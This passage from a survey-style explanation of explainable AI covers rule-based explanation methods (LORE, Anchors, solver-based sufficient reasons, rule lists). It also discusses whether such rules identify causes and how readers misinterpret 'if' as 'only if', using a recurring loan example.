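LORE, by Guidotti and colleagues, also dates from 2018. It first invents neighbours of the case with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution. The algorithm starts with copies of the case $x$ and runs for ten generations. In each one, it swaps feature values between some copies, changes others at random, and favours the copies $z$ that score highest on

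$$\text{fitness}(z) = 1_{f(x)=f(z)} + (1 - d(x,z)) - 1_{x=z},$$

where $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. The first term rewards getting the same decision from the model, the second rewards similarity to the case, and the third penalises exact duplicates. A second run rewards getting a different decision instead. The two runs produce 1,000 neighbours in total, with many of them close to the boundary where the decision changes.

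LORE then fits a decision tree to these neighbours, and the path that the case follows through the tree becomes the rule. In one of the paper's examples, the model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule is "25 or younger, works as a clerk and has an income of at most 900, so the model refuses". To find counterfactual rules, LORE takes all the paths that end in approval and keeps those with the fewest conditions that the applicant fails. In this example, four paths end in approval. LORE reports the two that require only one change, either a higher income or a different job, and drops the two that require two changes.

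The tree has an advantage over Anchors because it sets its own thresholds. Users of Anchors must first divide continuous features into bands, and the Alan Turing Institute notes in its guide to the method that this can create arbitrary thresholds. If the income bands broke at £25,000 and £35,000, no anchor could contain the lender's threshold of £30,000.

The tree is a surrogate, so its rules may not hold for the model. In the paper's tests, the tree and the model agreed on the original case about 96% of the time. On the altered case built from a counterfactual rule, they agreed only 59% of the time, so about two in five of the suggested changes would not have altered the model's decision. With simpler ways of generating neighbours, this second figure fell to between 35% and 50%. LORE does more than Anchors to show which conditions were necessary, but the counterfactual rules that show this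 are less reliable than the rest of its output. With the paper's settings, one explanation takes roughly 10,000 queries to the model, and the published method works only on tabular data.

### Exact methods

Exact methods work in the opposite direction from Anchors, starting with all the features of the case fixed and removing conditions as long as the rest still guarantee the decision. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) gives a procedure for any model that can be written as a set of constraints. In its tests on neural networks, each unit becomes an equation plus a yes-or-no variable for whether the unit is active.

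The next step needs a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. Remove one condition, and ask the solver for a case that meets all the remaining conditions but gets a different decision. If no such case exists, the condition was redundant and stays out. If the solver finds one, the condition goes back in. After one pass through the features, the remaining set $S$ satisfies

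$$\forall z: \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} z_i = x_i\Big) \rightarrow f(z) = f(x).$$

Every case $z$ that shares these feature values with $x$ must get the same decision, whereas Anchors requires this only of most sampled copies. One pass through the conditions is enough because a condition that is needed stays needed after others are removed.

The result is a sufficient reason. Each of its conditions is necessary to the rule, because the solver found an exception to the rule when that condition was removed. To check whether a condition is also necessary for the decision, the solver has to look for the necessary reasons.

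The early tests used small networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, finding one sufficient reason typically took less than a second. Finding the reason with the fewest conditions was much harder, and on three of the datasets the program could not do this for every case within half an hour. For images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, finding one sufficient reason took about 53 seconds on average, and the program could not find a reason with the fewest conditions for any image within an hour.

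### Checking anchors against proofs

A solver can also check a rule that came from another method, as *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) describes. Anchors does badly in such checks. Marques-Silva draws on several of them in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) to argue that methods like Anchors, which ignore a model's internal workings, produce sets of features that are "in the vast majority of cases" not sufficient for the prediction.

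*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) checked Anchors on 100 images from each of three collections. The parts of the image that Anchors named provably fixed the decision for 25% of the handwritten digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the exact method took two minutes for a digit and nearly three hours for a traffic sign.

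These figures are consistent with Anchors' own guarantee. A rule with one exception in a million copies easily passes Anchors' test but fails a proof. Neural networks can also change their decision after tiny, carefully chosen alterations to an image. Random sampling would hardly ever hit these alterations, but a solver will find them.

Some exceptions are also impossible in practice. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out that a solver treats every combination of feature values as possible, including a husband who isn't married. They show that the measured correctness of Anchors can improve significantly when the check excludes impossible combinations. Even so, an anchor doesn't guarantee the same prediction whenever its conditions hold.

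### How far proofs reach

Bassan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee than the one in the formula above. They let the pixels outside the rule vary only within a small distance of their original values. The decision therefore stays the same under slight changes to the rest of the image, but it might change if the background is replaced. This restriction is common in work on neural networks because it makes the proofs more feasible.

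The method also saves time by working on a smaller network, in which a single neuron stands in for several that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output. In the paper's toy example, the original network predicts class 2 for an input with three features. With features 2 and 3 fixed, the smaller network gives a range of 31 to 59 for class 2 and 12 to 28 for class 1. The class 2 range is entirely above the class 1 range, so these two features are sufficient in the original network too.

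With only feature 3 fixed, the ranges are 17 to 59 and 4 to 28. Because they overlap, they don't show whether feature 3 is sufficient on its own. The program then splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The new ranges, 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, no longer overlap, so feature 3 is sufficient. On the three image collections, the technique cut computing time by 36% to 56%.

More recent work has extended these methods to more networks, but not to the largest models. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times on small networks, but its method still takes about an hour per image on networks with tens of millions of parameters, even though these were trained to be easy to verify. It also covers only feedforward networks with one simple type of unit. *FAME* (2026) produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of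 image network, on CIFAR-10. Its explanations are provably sufficient but may contain redundant conditions, so it also measures how far they could be from a minimal explanation.

Large language models have billions of parameters and a different architecture, so they are far outside this range. Anchors needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so people can in principle use it on any model they can query. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a system that translates English into Portuguese, where the word for "this" depends on the gender of the noun. One rule was that if "This", "is" and "question" occur in the English sentence, the translation contains "Esta", the feminine form. The rule explains one word of the output, and they left explaining whole outputs to future work. Anybody who wants a rule for a chatbot's answer must likewise first choose a feature of the answer, such as whether the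 chatbot refused, and the rule will come without a proof.

### Models made of rules

Decision sets and rule lists need no search for conditions, because their rules are the decision procedure. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. A rule list is ordered, and the first rule whose conditions hold determines the decision. Some algorithms learn provably "optimal" rule lists, meaning that no other list of the permitted kind better balances accuracy on the training data against length. This guarantee applies to the list as a whole and doesn't make the explanation of any single decision complete.

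A printed rule can leave out part of the reason for a prediction. Yu and colleagues give a short list of rules that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000. The first rule predicts that married people do. The second predicts that men who are not husbands don't, and the list predicts that everyone else does. The second rule applies to a separated man, and it mentions only his sex and the fact that he is not a husband. But his marital status also matters, because the first rule would have applied instead if the data had listed him as married.

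The further down the list a rule is, the more it can leave out. Marques-Silva uses a list whose sixth rule has a single condition. For some cases that reach this rule, the decision is certain only with two more facts, which keep earlier rules from applying. The lender's formula, written as a list, has one rule for people with enough income and no default, one for people with a guarantor, and then "otherwise refuse". The printed rule for Carla would be "otherwise", which has no conditions.

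Decision trees have the reverse problem, since a path can contain unnecessary conditions. The smallest tree for the lender tests for a guarantor first, then income, then past defaults. One of its paths is "no guarantor, income of at least £30,000, past default, so refuse". The income condition is redundant, and a high income looks odd as a reason for refusing a loan. Testing for defaults before income would fix this path, but Carla's path would then list her clean record among the reasons for her refusal.

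Marques-Silva concludes that such models are not interpretable, if "interpretable" means giving short explanations without redundant conditions. This definition is demanding. A patient reader with the whole list can work out what a printed rule leaves out, which is impossible with a large neural network.

The other possible drawback is lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained rule lists, boosted trees (many small trees whose outputs are added up) and simplified neural networks on 62 tabular datasets. Average accuracy on new cases was about 76% for both the lists and the trees, and 80% for the networks. The lists lost little accuracy in this comparison, although the trees and networks were fairly small. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues say that almost no rule-based model is suitable, because there are too many features.

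### Why one decision can have several valid rules

When a decision has more than one sufficient reason, as Ben's approval does, an exact method returns whichever it reaches first. If the solver starts by trying to remove his income and then his clean record, both are redundant and the rule is "there is a guarantor". If it starts with the guarantor, that condition is redundant instead, and the rule is "income is at least £30,000 and there is no past default".

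Ignatiev and colleagues show the same effect in images of digits. When their program removed pixels one by one, starting from the top left corner, the remaining pixels were all towards the bottom of the image. When it started with the pixels furthest from the centre, it kept those in the middle. Both explanations were provably correct, but they suggest different things about what the network responds to.

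Methods that sample at random can give a different rule when rerun on the same case. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE and Anchors ten times on each case and measured how much the features in the rules overlapped, from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical sets. For one type of model on the German credit data, the average was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors. The two methods also gave different rules for the same applicant. Both rules included a critical credit history, but LORE added that the loan was above 836, that the applicant owned a home and that there were no other debtors, while Anchors added only that the loan ran for at most 18 months.

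The result also depends on how the method alters the case. For tables, Anchors keeps the features in the rule and takes all the others from a single real row of data, so combinations stay fairly realistic. For text, the method in the Anchors paper replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech, although *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* notes that the official code does this differently. For images, Anchors pastes the parts in the rule onto another picture, so one of the paper's rules for "beagle" is based on pictures in which pieces of a dog appear underwater or on a human body. *GANchors* (2019) objects that such pictures don't resemble the model's training data, and uses a generative model to make more realistic ones.

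*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* gives an example of how much a rule can depend on the way a method alters the case. A model classified the words "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as a negative film review. Anchors, which altered the text at random, gave a rule containing six of the seven words. The paper's own method replaced words with a marker for an unknown word, which the model happened to treat as positive. It found that "choose" alone was enough for a negative result, and so was "even". Only the replacements differed between the two tests, so a rule is hard to interpret without a description of how the method altered the case.

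Rules with exceptions can contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that two anchors with different predictions may cover the same new case, though they consider this unlikely. Rules without exceptions can't conflict, because the model gives each case only one decision.

### Short rules and long rules

A short rule is easy to read, but it may cover people who get different decisions from the model. If the lender's short income rule covered only three refused applicants instead of eight, its precision would be 57 in 60, or exactly 95%. Anchors could stop at that rule, even though it would wrongly predict loans for those three applicants.

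A short rule can also be a real discovery about a system. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about pictures. They found that, for a photograph of a dog, the word "What" in the question was enough to make it answer "dog", even when the question was "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?".

At the other extreme, a rule that lists every feature of the case always passes, but it covers hardly anyone else. Cases near the decision boundary need rules almost this specific. In one example from the Anchors paper, a model gives a 57% probability that a man earns over $50,000, and the anchor needs nine of his twelve features, including his age band, occupation and country. A reader learns little from such a rule except that the case was a close call. Average coverage in the paper's tests ranged from about 29% of new cases for a loan model to 1% for a neural network that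 predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested. Showing several rules increases coverage. For another rearrest model, single rules covered about 5% of cases on average, while ten well-chosen rules together covered about half.

Rules that are proven to hold tend to be the longest. In tests by Ignatiev and colleagues, the average sufficient reason contained about 60% of a case's features. It had 20 conditions for one dataset with 25 features, and about 500 pixels for images of digits. Few people would find a rule with 20 conditions helpful, even with a proof that it holds.

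The rules are this long partly because the solver has to rule out impossible combinations. Yu and colleagues shorten them by giving the solver background knowledge automatically extracted from the training data, such as "if someone is a husband, they are married". For rule lists, this reduced the average size of the smallest sufficient reasons from 7.5 conditions to 3.7 on an income dataset, and from 9.5 to 5.6 on a reoffending dataset.

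Background knowledge also makes necessary reasons longer, because it rules out combinations that cannot occur. Without it, the separated man's marital status is a necessary reason by itself, because listing him as married would change the prediction. But he is also listed as "not in family", and the background knowledge in this example is that every man listed that way is separated. Both entries therefore have to change to get the other prediction, so the necessary reason includes both.

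The shorter rules are certain only for people who fit the patterns in the background knowledge, a condition that is not included in the rules. Those patterns held for over 99% of new cases on average, but not for all of them. The program can list the patterns that a particular explanation relied on, so that a user can judge whether they make sense, but the user then has to read more, which offsets some of the benefit of the shorter rule.

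## Does a rule tell what caused the decision?

A rule links a decision to certain conditions, but it doesn't show that those conditions caused the decision. Readers can easily miss this difference. Given the rule "Anna has an income of at least £30,000 and no past default, so the model approves", they may conclude that the model approved Anna because of her income and her clean record.

The word "because" also confuses the two questions that came up with MYCIN: what caused the program's output, and what causes the real-world event that the output is about. Lenders use models to predict who will repay, so a reader may conclude that a good income and a clean record cause people to repay. Perhaps they do, but nobody can learn that from the model alone.

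*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the field, combines this distinction with the one between causes and mere correlations. That gives four possibilities, and the lender provides an example of each.

| | Read as a statement about the model | Read as a statement about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the feature changes the output | Correct: "The model approved Anna because of her income" | Unfounded: "Anna will repay because of her income" |
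| The feature only goes along with the output | Wrong: "The model approved Anna because of her postcode" | Unfounded: "People in Anna's postcode repay because they live there" |

Only the top left cell is free of error. Afroogh and colleagues write that explainable AI by default "explains the model, not the world", but words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" can lead people to read it as an explanation of the world.

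### Rules that name a feature the model ignores

Even a very precise rule can fall in the bottom left cell, where it predicts decisions but doesn't explain them. Suppose 100 applicants live in one postcode. The model approves 95 of them because they have the required income and no past default, and it refuses the other five. The rule "if an applicant lives in this postcode, the model approves" then has a precision of 95%. But the lender's formula doesn't include postcodes, so moving house wouldn't change the decision for any of these applicants.

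Mistakes of this kind can be serious. Afroogh and colleagues mention a criminal justice model that, according to a poor explanation, depended on race. The model more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in that dataset.

The postcode rule looks good because the count uses real applicants, whose features are correlated. Anchors avoids this problem with tables because it fills in the features outside the rule from a randomly chosen row. If the model approves 55% of all applicants, it will approve about 55% of the copies with this postcode and about the same share with any other. Adding the postcode doesn't make a rule more precise, so the search has no basis for choosing it. A surrogate tree could easily split on the postcode, because it is trained on real applicants and the correlation remains in its data.

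Mixing features freely produces some copies that couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The model does give an output for this applicant, so this is a fair test of what the program does. However, the training data contained nobody like that, and no real person will ever receive the decision. Using only realistic copies removes this problem, but the postcode can then appear in the rule again, because a realistic applicant from this postcode usually has the income.

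The same choice arises with exact methods. If all 100 people from the postcode had the income and a clean record, a program that extracts background knowledge from the data might find this pattern. A solver using it could then prove that the postcode alone guarantees approval. The proof would be valid for everyone who fits the pattern, but the postcode still wouldn't cause anything the model does.

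### What caused Ben's approval?

The simplest test for a cause, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have occurred without it. A fact passes if it was necessary in the particular case, as Anna's income was. Anyone who can query the model can run this test by changing one entry and comparing the two outputs, without knowing how the model works inside.

The test gives the wrong answer for Ben, who qualified in two ways. No single fact about him passes it, but something about him clearly caused the approval. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

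The best-known solution is from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who have revised it several times. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, builds on the latest version. Take some facts $X = x$ and an outcome $Y = y$ that both really occurred. The facts are an actual cause of the outcome if there are different values $x'$, and possibly some other facts $W = w$ to hold at their real values, such that

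$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\; Y \neq y,$$

and no smaller set of facts than $X$ would do. The brackets contain the changes somebody makes, and the rest of the formula describes the result.

For Ben, {income, guarantor} is an actual cause, because changing both leads to a refusal and changing either one alone does not. {No default, guarantor} is another. These are also his two necessary reasons from the logical analysis. The two analyses agree if every input to the model can change without affecting the others. Holding some inputs at their real values then makes no difference, so the actual causes are the smallest sets of facts whose change alters the decision. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) likewise treats a pair of facts as the cause of an overdetermined outcome when both must change to alter it.

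Some people will find it odd that Ben's guarantor isn't a cause in its own right. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) uses a version of actual causation that allows single facts to be causes of different strengths. To test Ben's income, first take away his guarantor. The decision stays the same. Now lower his income, and the model refuses him. His income is therefore a cause, though a weaker one than Anna's, which needs no such preparation. The features that have to change beforehand are the contingency set. The usual measure of a fact's responsibility for the outcome is

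$$\frac{1}{1+k},$$

where $k$ is the size of the smallest contingency set that works. Anna's income has a responsibility of 1. Ben's income, clean record and guarantor have 1/2 each. Anything that isn't a cause, such as a postcode, has a responsibility of 0.

Beckers proposes another definition, based on sufficiency. A fact is an actual cause if it belongs to a sufficient explanation without redundant parts, and some other value of the same feature would not have improved that explanation. Beckers proves that the first condition is enough when the features don't affect one another. Each of Ben's guarantor, income and clean record is then a cause by itself.

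The definitions differ on whether the guarantor is a cause, half of a cause or a cause with a responsibility of one half. In Ben's case, though, they all identify the same three facts and exclude the postcode, and this agreement matters more in practice than the difference in wording.

A rule identifies causes of the output if its conditions form a sufficient reason even when impossible combinations of the other features are taken into account. Each condition is then a cause by Beckers's definition and at least part of a cause by Halpern and Pearl's. A rule from an exact method meets this standard as long as the method uses no background knowledge. A rule from Anchors may not, because it can include redundant conditions or omit needed ones.

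Even a rule that meets the standard may leave out causes, as the guarantor rule does for Ben. That rule also doesn't show that the approval was overdetermined, so Ben might wrongly believe that he would not have been approved without his guarantor.

Finding all the actual causes takes a lot of computing. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast, and that few practical methods exist. It proposes approximate algorithms whose precision the user can adjust. It also distinguishes actual causation, which concerns one event, from general causation, as in "smoking causes cancer". Rules blur this distinction because even a local rule has the form of a general statement.

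### How often a condition makes the difference

Pearl also defined two probabilities that turn the but-for test into a measure. For a condition $x$ and an outcome $y$, with $x'$ and $y'$ for their absence, they are

$$\text{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad \text{PS} = P(y_x \mid x', y').$$

The subscript marks a change that somebody makes. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that removing the condition would remove the outcome, in cases that have both the condition and the outcome. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that adding the condition would produce the outcome, in cases that have neither.

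In the example of the lender with 1,000 applicants, the income's probability of necessity is 67%, the same as Mothilal and Tan's $\alpha$ in its simplest version. The model refused 400 low earners, of whom the 160 without a past default would have been approved with a higher income. The probability of sufficiency is therefore 40%, far below the 90% precision of the rule "income is at least £30,000, so the model approves". The rule is accurate for people who already have the income, most of whom also have a clean record, but it is a poor guide to what the income would do for those who don't have it.

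Both probabilities are zero for the postcode, despite the 95% precision, because changing the postcode never changes anyone's loan decision.

These probabilities are usually hard to measure. A patient who took a drug and recovered can't go back and skip it, so doctors have to use other patients to estimate what would have happened without it. Measuring them is easier with a model, because we can run it on the same application twice and change one entry the second time.

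The answer still depends on which cases we count. Among refused low earners with a clean record, the income's probability of sufficiency is 100%, and among those with a past default and no guarantor it is zero. Carla needs the figure for applicants like her, not the 40% for everybody.

Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, examine this problem using medical datasets on cervical cancer, heart disease and diabetes. Their scores resemble Pearl's. To score a feature's sufficiency, they take cases near the patient's that have a different value for that feature and a different prediction, change the feature to the patient's value, and count how many switch to the patient's prediction. They compare several ways of choosing the nearby cases, including taking equal numbers with each prediction and taking 75%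 from the patient's own class. They assume that each feature can change independently, and leave causal relationships between features to future work.

### When one feature changes another

That assumption is harmless for the entries on a form. It is seldom true of people, whose savings usually depend on what they earn. Beckers illustrates the difference with a bank that grants a loan if

$$\text{income} + 5 \times \text{savings} > 225{,}000.$$

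An applicant's savings are an initial deposit plus 30% of their income. People with more than a million in savings also take out a safety deposit box at the bank.

If everyone with a safety deposit box gets a loan, a model trained on the bank's decisions might learn the rule "has a safety deposit box, so gets the loan". Beckers describes this rule as an anchor, and it has no exceptions. But taking out a box would not help anyone get a loan, because the bank looks only at income and savings. The trained model may still use the box, so changing that entry could change its prediction. The box would then be a cause of the model's output but not of the bank's decision.

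Now suppose the bank refuses somebody with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. If their savings had stayed the same, they would have needed to earn just over 25,000 more to be approved. But a higher income would also have raised their savings, so just over 10,000 more would have been enough. Both figures are correct, but the larger one applies when somebody edits only the income on a form, and the smaller one when the person really earned more.

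Sufficiency also comes in different strengths when features affect one another. An income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 lead to savings of 40,000, which is enough for a loan. Beckers calls this weak sufficiency, because it holds only if nothing interferes with the savings. If the applicant is told that their income and deposit are sufficient and then spends 20,000 of their savings, the bank will refuse the loan. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient, because they guarantee the loan whatever happens to everything else. The sufficient reasons of the logical analysis are also directly sufficient. Beckers suggests that explanations relying on anything weaker should also list which features must be left alone.

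When features affect one another, a condition can belong to a sufficient explanation without redundant parts and still not be a cause. In another of Beckers's examples, a short circuit starts a fire in an office, the fire sets off the sprinklers, and the sprinklers save the building. Given working sprinklers, the fire is sufficient for the building to survive, but nobody would say that the building survived because of the fire. Beckers's definition correctly rules out the fire as a cause, because the absence of a fire would have explained the survival better, without relying on the sprinklers.

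Beckers proves that all these distinctions disappear if no feature affects another, so logic alone can identify the causes of a program's output as long as its inputs can change one at a time. Predicting what would happen if a person changed also requires knowing how that person's features affect one another, and the model doesn't contain this information.

### From the output to the world

A feature can cause a model's output without influencing the real-world outcome that the model predicts. Suppose a model estimates people's salaries from photographs and has learned to use their clothes. The rule "wears expensive clothes, so has a high salary" may be precise and free of redundant conditions. Putting on a better suit will raise the estimate but not the salary, because the expensive clothes are an effect of the salary, not a cause of it. Effects are often excellent predictors of their causes,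 and training a model only to predict does not discourage it from using them.

In other cases, a third factor affects both the feature and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. People in a wealthy postcode may repay more reliably because their families can help them in a bad year. A model that used postcodes would then predict well, and a rule could correctly include the postcode as a cause of the model's output. But moving someone to that postcode would not make them more able to repay.

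The way data is selected can also create a misleading pattern, a problem called selection bias. The lender has repayment records only for people it approved, and every low earner among them had a guarantor. If having a guarantor makes people more likely to repay, low earners in these records may appear to repay as well as anybody else, and a new model trained on the records could treat a low income as no extra risk.

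Afroogh and colleagues describe a case in which a feature matters to the model but has no statistical connection with the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Suppose age is unrelated to default, but older people have had longer to save. A model may then use age to work out whether someone's savings are high for their age, since £10,000 means more at 25 than at 60. Changing the age changes the output, so age belongs in the explanation, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that younger people are better or worse at repaying.

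A rule can fully account for a model's output and still omit the main causes of the event the model predicts, because some of those causes are not in the model's inputs. People who have repaid reliably for years may default because they fall ill or lose their job. An application form can't record events that haven't happened yet, so no rule about the model can mention them.

Afroogh and colleagues also cite a language model that chose protocols for brain scans. An attribution method highlighted words that were important to the model, since removing them made its performance much worse. But experts found that the highlighted words often left out the medically decisive concepts and included generic or irrelevant terms. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the explanations often misrepresented the model's reasoning. The evidence also fits another explanation, that the highlighting was roughly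 right about the model and the model was relying on the wrong words. An expert who checks the highlighted words only against medical knowledge can't tell which of the two was at fault.

Determining what causes the real event requires an experiment or assumptions about how the data arose. Without either, explanations of a model can serve at most as hints for generating hypotheses, according to Afroogh and colleagues. Such hints can still be useful, because a rule that names an unexpected feature may give a researcher a good reason to run the experiment.

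### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

It is usually impossible to compare a model's reasons with the true ones, because nobody knows the true ones completely. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, got round this by using an invented law, which the researcher Trevor Bench-Capon had devised for an earlier study. Under this law, a pensioner can claim a benefit for visiting their spouse in hospital if all six of these conditions hold:

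- The pensioner is at least 60 if a woman, or at least 65 if a man.
- They have paid at least four of the last five contributions.
- They are the patient's spouse.
- They are not absent from the UK.
- They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
- They live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The researchers generated cases, half of them eligible, each with 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones. They trained small neural networks to predict who was eligible, using two kinds of training data. In one, the ineligible people had mostly random features, so they usually failed several conditions. In the other, each ineligible person failed exactly one condition.

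To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers then built test cases that met every condition but one and varied only the features in the remaining condition. This is the but-for test again. A network can do well on these cases only if it has learned that remaining condition.

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary cases | When only age and sex matter | When only distance and patient type matter |
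|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, mostly several failures | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 cases, one failure each | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 cases, mostly several failures | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases, one failure each | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The network in the top row is almost perfectly accurate on ordinary cases but does little better than chance on the last two tests. The reason is overdetermination. Someone who fails four conditions would still be ineligible if they failed only three, so the network can ignore some conditions and rarely make a mistake. Knowing only four of the six conditions is enough to reach 98.95% accuracy on ordinary cases. Training on twenty times as much data of the same kind helped only a little, but training on data in which every failure had a single cause helped a great deal, even though the smaller network trained this way did slightly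 worse on ordinary cases.

A rule can also have high precision while leaving out a third of the law. Half of the ordinary cases are eligible, and a rule that lists only those four conditions would cover all the eligible ones. It would also wrongly cover the 1.05% of cases in which people fail only the two missing conditions. About 98% of the people it covers would therefore be eligible, which is well above a 95% threshold.

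Steging and colleagues tested whether SHAP and LIME, which give weights rather than rules, would reveal the problem. They did for the network in the top row. The person's sex and the type of patient were missing from the 20 most influential features, and distance mattered about as much as the irrelevant features. With 50,000 cases of the same kind, distance and patient type received high weights, as they should have, but the network still got more than a third of the special distance cases wrong. The weights couldn't show that it was using the right features in the wrong way.

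The distance condition is especially hard to express in weights. Living far from the hospital counts in favour of one person and against another, depending on the type of patient, so neither feature has a consistent effect by itself. The fraud filter that compares two addresses has the same structure. A rule can state such a combination directly, as in "the patient is an out-patient and the distance is at least 50 miles". An accurate set of rules for the 50,000-case network might therefore have exposed the fault that the weights did not show, but this experiment didn't test that. A reader would also have needed to know the law to notice that the rules departed from it.

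### Must an explanation be causal?

Some researchers think that an explanation has to give causes. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review of counterfactual methods, argues that explainable AI has to provide causal understanding and that existing methods lack the causal grounding for it. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, goes further, arguing that the field's main questions are all causal, even when they don't appear to be. On this view, answering "Why are most successful applicants male?" requires a causal model of the world, and answering a question about the internal workings of an AI system requires a causal model of the system. Karimi offers a proof that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering such questions. But Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches what the true causal model predicts.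 The need for the true model follows largely from that definition, and the proof doesn't show that partial answers are worthless.

The doubts about counterfactual explanations have a good answer, at least for the model's output. The philosopher James Woodward counts one thing as a direct cause of another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. When the possible causes are a model's inputs, every correct counterfactual explanation passes this test, because it describes an input change that alters the output. If the change involves several features, the group is a cause and each feature is part of that cause.

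Counterfactual explanations aren't guaranteed to list every cause of a decision. Most methods look for the smallest change that would alter the decision, so a feature that matters only at extreme values may never appear. The model's owner can also hide a cause by choosing how to measure the size of a change. A dishonest lender could make a change of race always count as larger than any other change. Race would then stay out of the explanations whenever some other change was enough to alter the decision, however much race affected the lender's decisions. Somebody who suspects discrimination therefore needs a list of all the causes.

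A single rule does worse than a counterfactual explanation on Woodward's account. Beckers quotes Woodward's requirement that an explanation answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question". "There is a guarantor, so the model approves" doesn't answer any such question for Ben, because it covers only people with a guarantor, all of whom get the same decision. A complete rule list or decision tree does answer such questions, and so does a rule with a contrasting half if the contrast is true of the model.

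Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, accepts that explanations should answer what-if questions but argues that "cause" is the wrong word for a model. A trained model is a mathematical function, and its output depends on its input roughly as a sum depends on the numbers added. The computer that runs the model does involve causal processes, and some philosophers think explanations describe these. Buijsman replies that the same model can run on many computers, and that people who ask about its decisions aren't asking about electric charges in a chip. In this view, an explanation need only show how the output would differ if the input did.

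This disagreement has few practical consequences for rules. Whether or not the dependence counts as causal, we check it by changing the input and running the model again, as Buijsman also recommends. The postcode fails that check either way. The difference would matter only if a bug or hardware fault made a particular computer depart from the function it was supposed to calculate. The faulty machine would then cause the output, and no rule about the function could explain it.

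There are also explanations that aren't meant to be causal. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, point out that explaining a belief differs from explaining a fact. If someone asks why you believe it rained last night, you might answer that the grass is wet. The wet grass is a good reason for the belief, though it didn't cause the rain. A model's prediction is like a belief in this respect. "Wears expensive clothes" can be a sound reason for predicting a high salary, and the rule misleads only readers who think the clothes caused the salary. Yuan and colleagues add that in many fields nobody knows the causal relationships yet, so allowing only causal explanations would leave those fields with none.

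People can also ask why the model makes its decisions this way. Buijsman's example is facial recognition, where some systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin. The cause was the training data, which consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, and the gap became much smaller once developers used more representative data. A rule can correctly describe how such a system treats one photograph without mentioning the training data.

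## What do people infer from a rule beyond what it says?

According to Anna's rule, the lender's model approves any applicant with an income of at least £30,000 and no past default. This is true of everyone the rule covers, but the model also approves applicants at any income who have a guarantor. Many people who read the rule will wrongly conclude that applicants with lower incomes don't get loans, which doesn't follow from the rule.

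### Hearing "if" as "only if"

The rule has the form "if A, then Y". Logicians call the step from "no A" to "no Y" denying the antecedent, and the step from "Y" to "A" affirming the consequent. Both are fallacies, but both would be valid if the rule meant "Y if and only if A". In 1971 the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky coined the term "conditional perfection" for the habit of hearing "if" as "if and only if". Their best-known example is the promise "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars". Taken literally, the promise doesn't cover what happens if you don't mow it, but nearly everyone understands that you won't get the money.

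This inference is sensible in conversation because people expect a speaker to mention what matters. If the five dollars were coming anyway, there would be no reason to bring up the lawn. Programs that produce rules don't follow this convention. Anchors and the exact methods return a single rule, however many others lead to the same decision.

People are also less likely to make the mistake when another route to the outcome comes to mind. In experiments the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989, people read that a student would study late in the library if she had an essay to write. Many concluded that she wouldn't study late without an essay. Far fewer did so when they also read that she would study late if she had textbooks to read. Anna's rule wouldn't bring another route to mind for an applicant who has never thought of finding a guarantor. Printing Ben's other rule next to it, "there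 is a guarantor, so the model approves", probably would bring that route to mind.

The error can affect many people. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, 500 have an income below £30,000, and the model approves 100 of them. Someone who hears Anna's rule as "only if" will expect all 500 to be refused and be wrong about a fifth of them. Someone who infers a good income from an approval will be wrong about 100 of the 550 approved applicants. The first mistake is more harmful because it may lead a low earner with a guarantor not to apply.

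Anna is unlikely to notice the problem, because she has no guarantor and the stronger reading happens to be right about her. Ben could get the same rule, draw the same conclusion about himself and be wrong. A reader who has the lender's whole formula avoids the problem, because the formula lists every way of getting a loan.

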